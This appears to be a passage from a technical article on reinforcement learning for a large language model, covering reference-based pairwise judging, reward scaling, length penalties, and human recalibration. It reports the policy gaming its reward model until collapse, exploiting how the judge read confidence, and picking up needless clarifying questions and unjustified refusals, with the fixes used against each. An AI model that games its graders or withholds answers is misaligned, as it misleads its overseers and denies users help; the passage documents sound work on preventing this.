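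Part of the speed may come from the size of the advantages. Choi and colleagues prove that the noise in an update has an average squared size

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

times as large as in GRPO, which is 1.71 for eight rollouts. The advantages are thus about 1.3 times as large, which makes the same KL penalty relatively weaker. The rank-based policies did move away from the starting policy faster. Comparing the two methods after equal numbers of steps therefore compares policies at different distances from the starting policy, and a GRPO run with a weaker penalty might close some of the gap.

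### Fixed references in a large model

Reflection kept fixed references for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them for each token. The company used comparisons with these references to train one version of the model for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. It later combined this version with another trained for coding and other technical work.

The training prompts were public questions that asked for general knowledge or advice, and each had one stored reference. To choose it, Reflection collected responses from several models and put the models in a fixed order of priority. The first response in that order to pass two checks, one of each factual claim and one of whether the information was up to date, became the reference. Reflection dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no response passed.

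This procedure treats difficulty and accuracy as separate requirements. The choice of model sets the difficulty, and the checks guard against errors in the reference. A reference doesn't have to be excellent to be useful, but it should be correct, because a judge could mark down a correct rollout for disagreeing with an incorrect reference.

Reflection found it hard to choose references of the right difficulty. The policy already beat the easiest references at the start of training, and by the end it also beat nearly all of those from mid-sized models. References that suit one starting policy may also be too easy for a better one. Successive rounds of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the starting policy's estimated win rate against GLM-5.2, a rival open-weight model, from about 24% to 37%.

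A pairwise judge compared each rollout with the reference on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. It gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against the rollout to strongly in favour, and Reflection converted these to rewards between 0 and 1. Using five levels delays saturation. If all eight rollouts in a group win, a binary reward gives them the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With five levels, if each win is equally likely to be narrow or clear, 99% of such groups still contain different rewards.

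These verdicts worked better than two alternatives. When a judge scored one response at a time, the scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would correct for a narrow range, so the worse results probably came from noise that was large relative to the remaining differences, as in *ArenaRL*. Rewards taken from the judge's token probabilities were close to the maximum even when the rollout was barely better than the reference or no better at all.

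Reflection put the rollout before the reference on some prompts and after it on others, but kept the order the same for all rollouts to a given prompt. This cancels a constant position bias within the group without requiring the judge to compare each pair in both orders. The cancellation is imperfect near the ends of the scale, where a bias towards the rollout can place both a good and a very good response in the top level.

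### Three versions of the training

Reflection went through three versions of this training and tracked each with a separate automatic evaluation:

| Version | Change from the previous version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | Peaked early, then collapsed |
| Second | Stronger judges and stronger references | Levelled off early |
| Third | Fixes for reward hacking | Rose throughout and finished highest |

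The first version collapsed because the policy learned to exploit its reward model. So a policy can also game automatic comparisons with a fixed baseline, even when the grader takes both responses as input.

The second version changed both the judges and the references, so it's unclear which change prevented another collapse. The stronger judges are the more likely cause, because a stronger reference makes winning harder but doesn't help the judge recognise an exploit. The move to the third version gives clearer evidence that correcting specific exploits matters, although Reflection doesn't separate the effects of the individual fixes.

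### Penalties for what the judge overlooks

One correction subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the length of the final answer, because the judge preferred longer responses. This penalty is easier to set when the reward has a limit. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for every 500 tokens. Moving from the worst verdict to the best adds only 1 to the reward, so adding more than 5,000 tokens always lowers the total. With a raw score, a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty for any length.

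Another problem came partly from different training tasks. Beam also practised helping simulated users, some of whom left out information that the model had to ask for. It then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added two graders to catch this and related habits:

- The first looks for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and praise of the response's own quality.
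- The second looks for withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering, or refusing without good reason.

The company checked each type of flag against human labels and gave more weight to the more reliable types. Each grader produces a factor that multiplies the comparison reward. For example, a response with a reward of 0.75 and a factor of 0.6 gets 0.45, below an unflagged response that earned 0.5. The penalties reduced follow-up questions and requests for clarification.

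Like the penalties that Baldo and colleagues added to raw scores, these factors can move an exploit below an honest response, which a sigmoid can't do. Multiplying works only because the rewards are never negative. With raw scores, a factor of 0.5 would raise a flagged response from −4 to −2, rewarding the fault. The factor also has no effect on a reward of 0.

Grading on more levels isn't always safer. In a separate part of training, on factual questions, Reflection first graded answers on five levels that took account of how confident they sounded. The policy learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence, and the company switched to three levels, for correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of not knowing.

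### Predicting which exploits will spread

Engineers can look for likely exploits before training begins. Suppose a fraction f of rollouts shows some behaviour, and these rollouts score g standard deviations higher than the others in their group. Reflection models the change in the behaviour's log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)), as

change per step ≈ 2c × g × f(1 − f)

where c is the constant from the earlier formula. If g is positive the behaviour spreads, and if g is negative it dies out. The company measured f and g on a few dozen groups of rollouts before training, and correctly predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. It used these predictions to design filters and changes to the reward that suppressed unnecessary formatting and template-like answers.

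The formula also implies that an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If g stays constant, growing from 1% to 10% of rollouts takes about 3.6 times as long as growing from 10% to 90%. This resembles the sudden rise in reward and length when Echo-N1's developers trained on raw scores. An early check can also find less while an exploit is rare, because a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses would turn up only two or three times in 30 groups of eight, too few to measure g reliably.

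### Fresh human judgements

A policy can also discover exploits that no grader is designed to detect. Reflection relied on people to find these. Every two weeks, annotators compared responses from the latest versions of the model and from similar outside models on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. The company used the results to recalibrate both the training judge and the evaluation judge.

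Early on, people's preferences depended most on coverage, meaning whether a response dealt with every part of the request. As the model improved and its responses became more complete, focus mattered more and coverage less. A judge calibrated only on early responses would have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to care more about brevity and relevance, and this would have encouraged the policy to keep adding material.

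For the automatic evaluation, the second judge compared models with six reference models, from weak to strong, on 455 prompts. Reflection fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the outcomes and used it to predict that Beam would win 56.5% of the time against GLM-5.2. Human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

The close match is good evidence that the final policy hadn't simply learned to exploit the judge. But agreement to within 0.2 percentage points is partly luck, because with 300 prompts, as in the larger of the fortnightly rounds, a measured win rate has a standard error of about 3 points.
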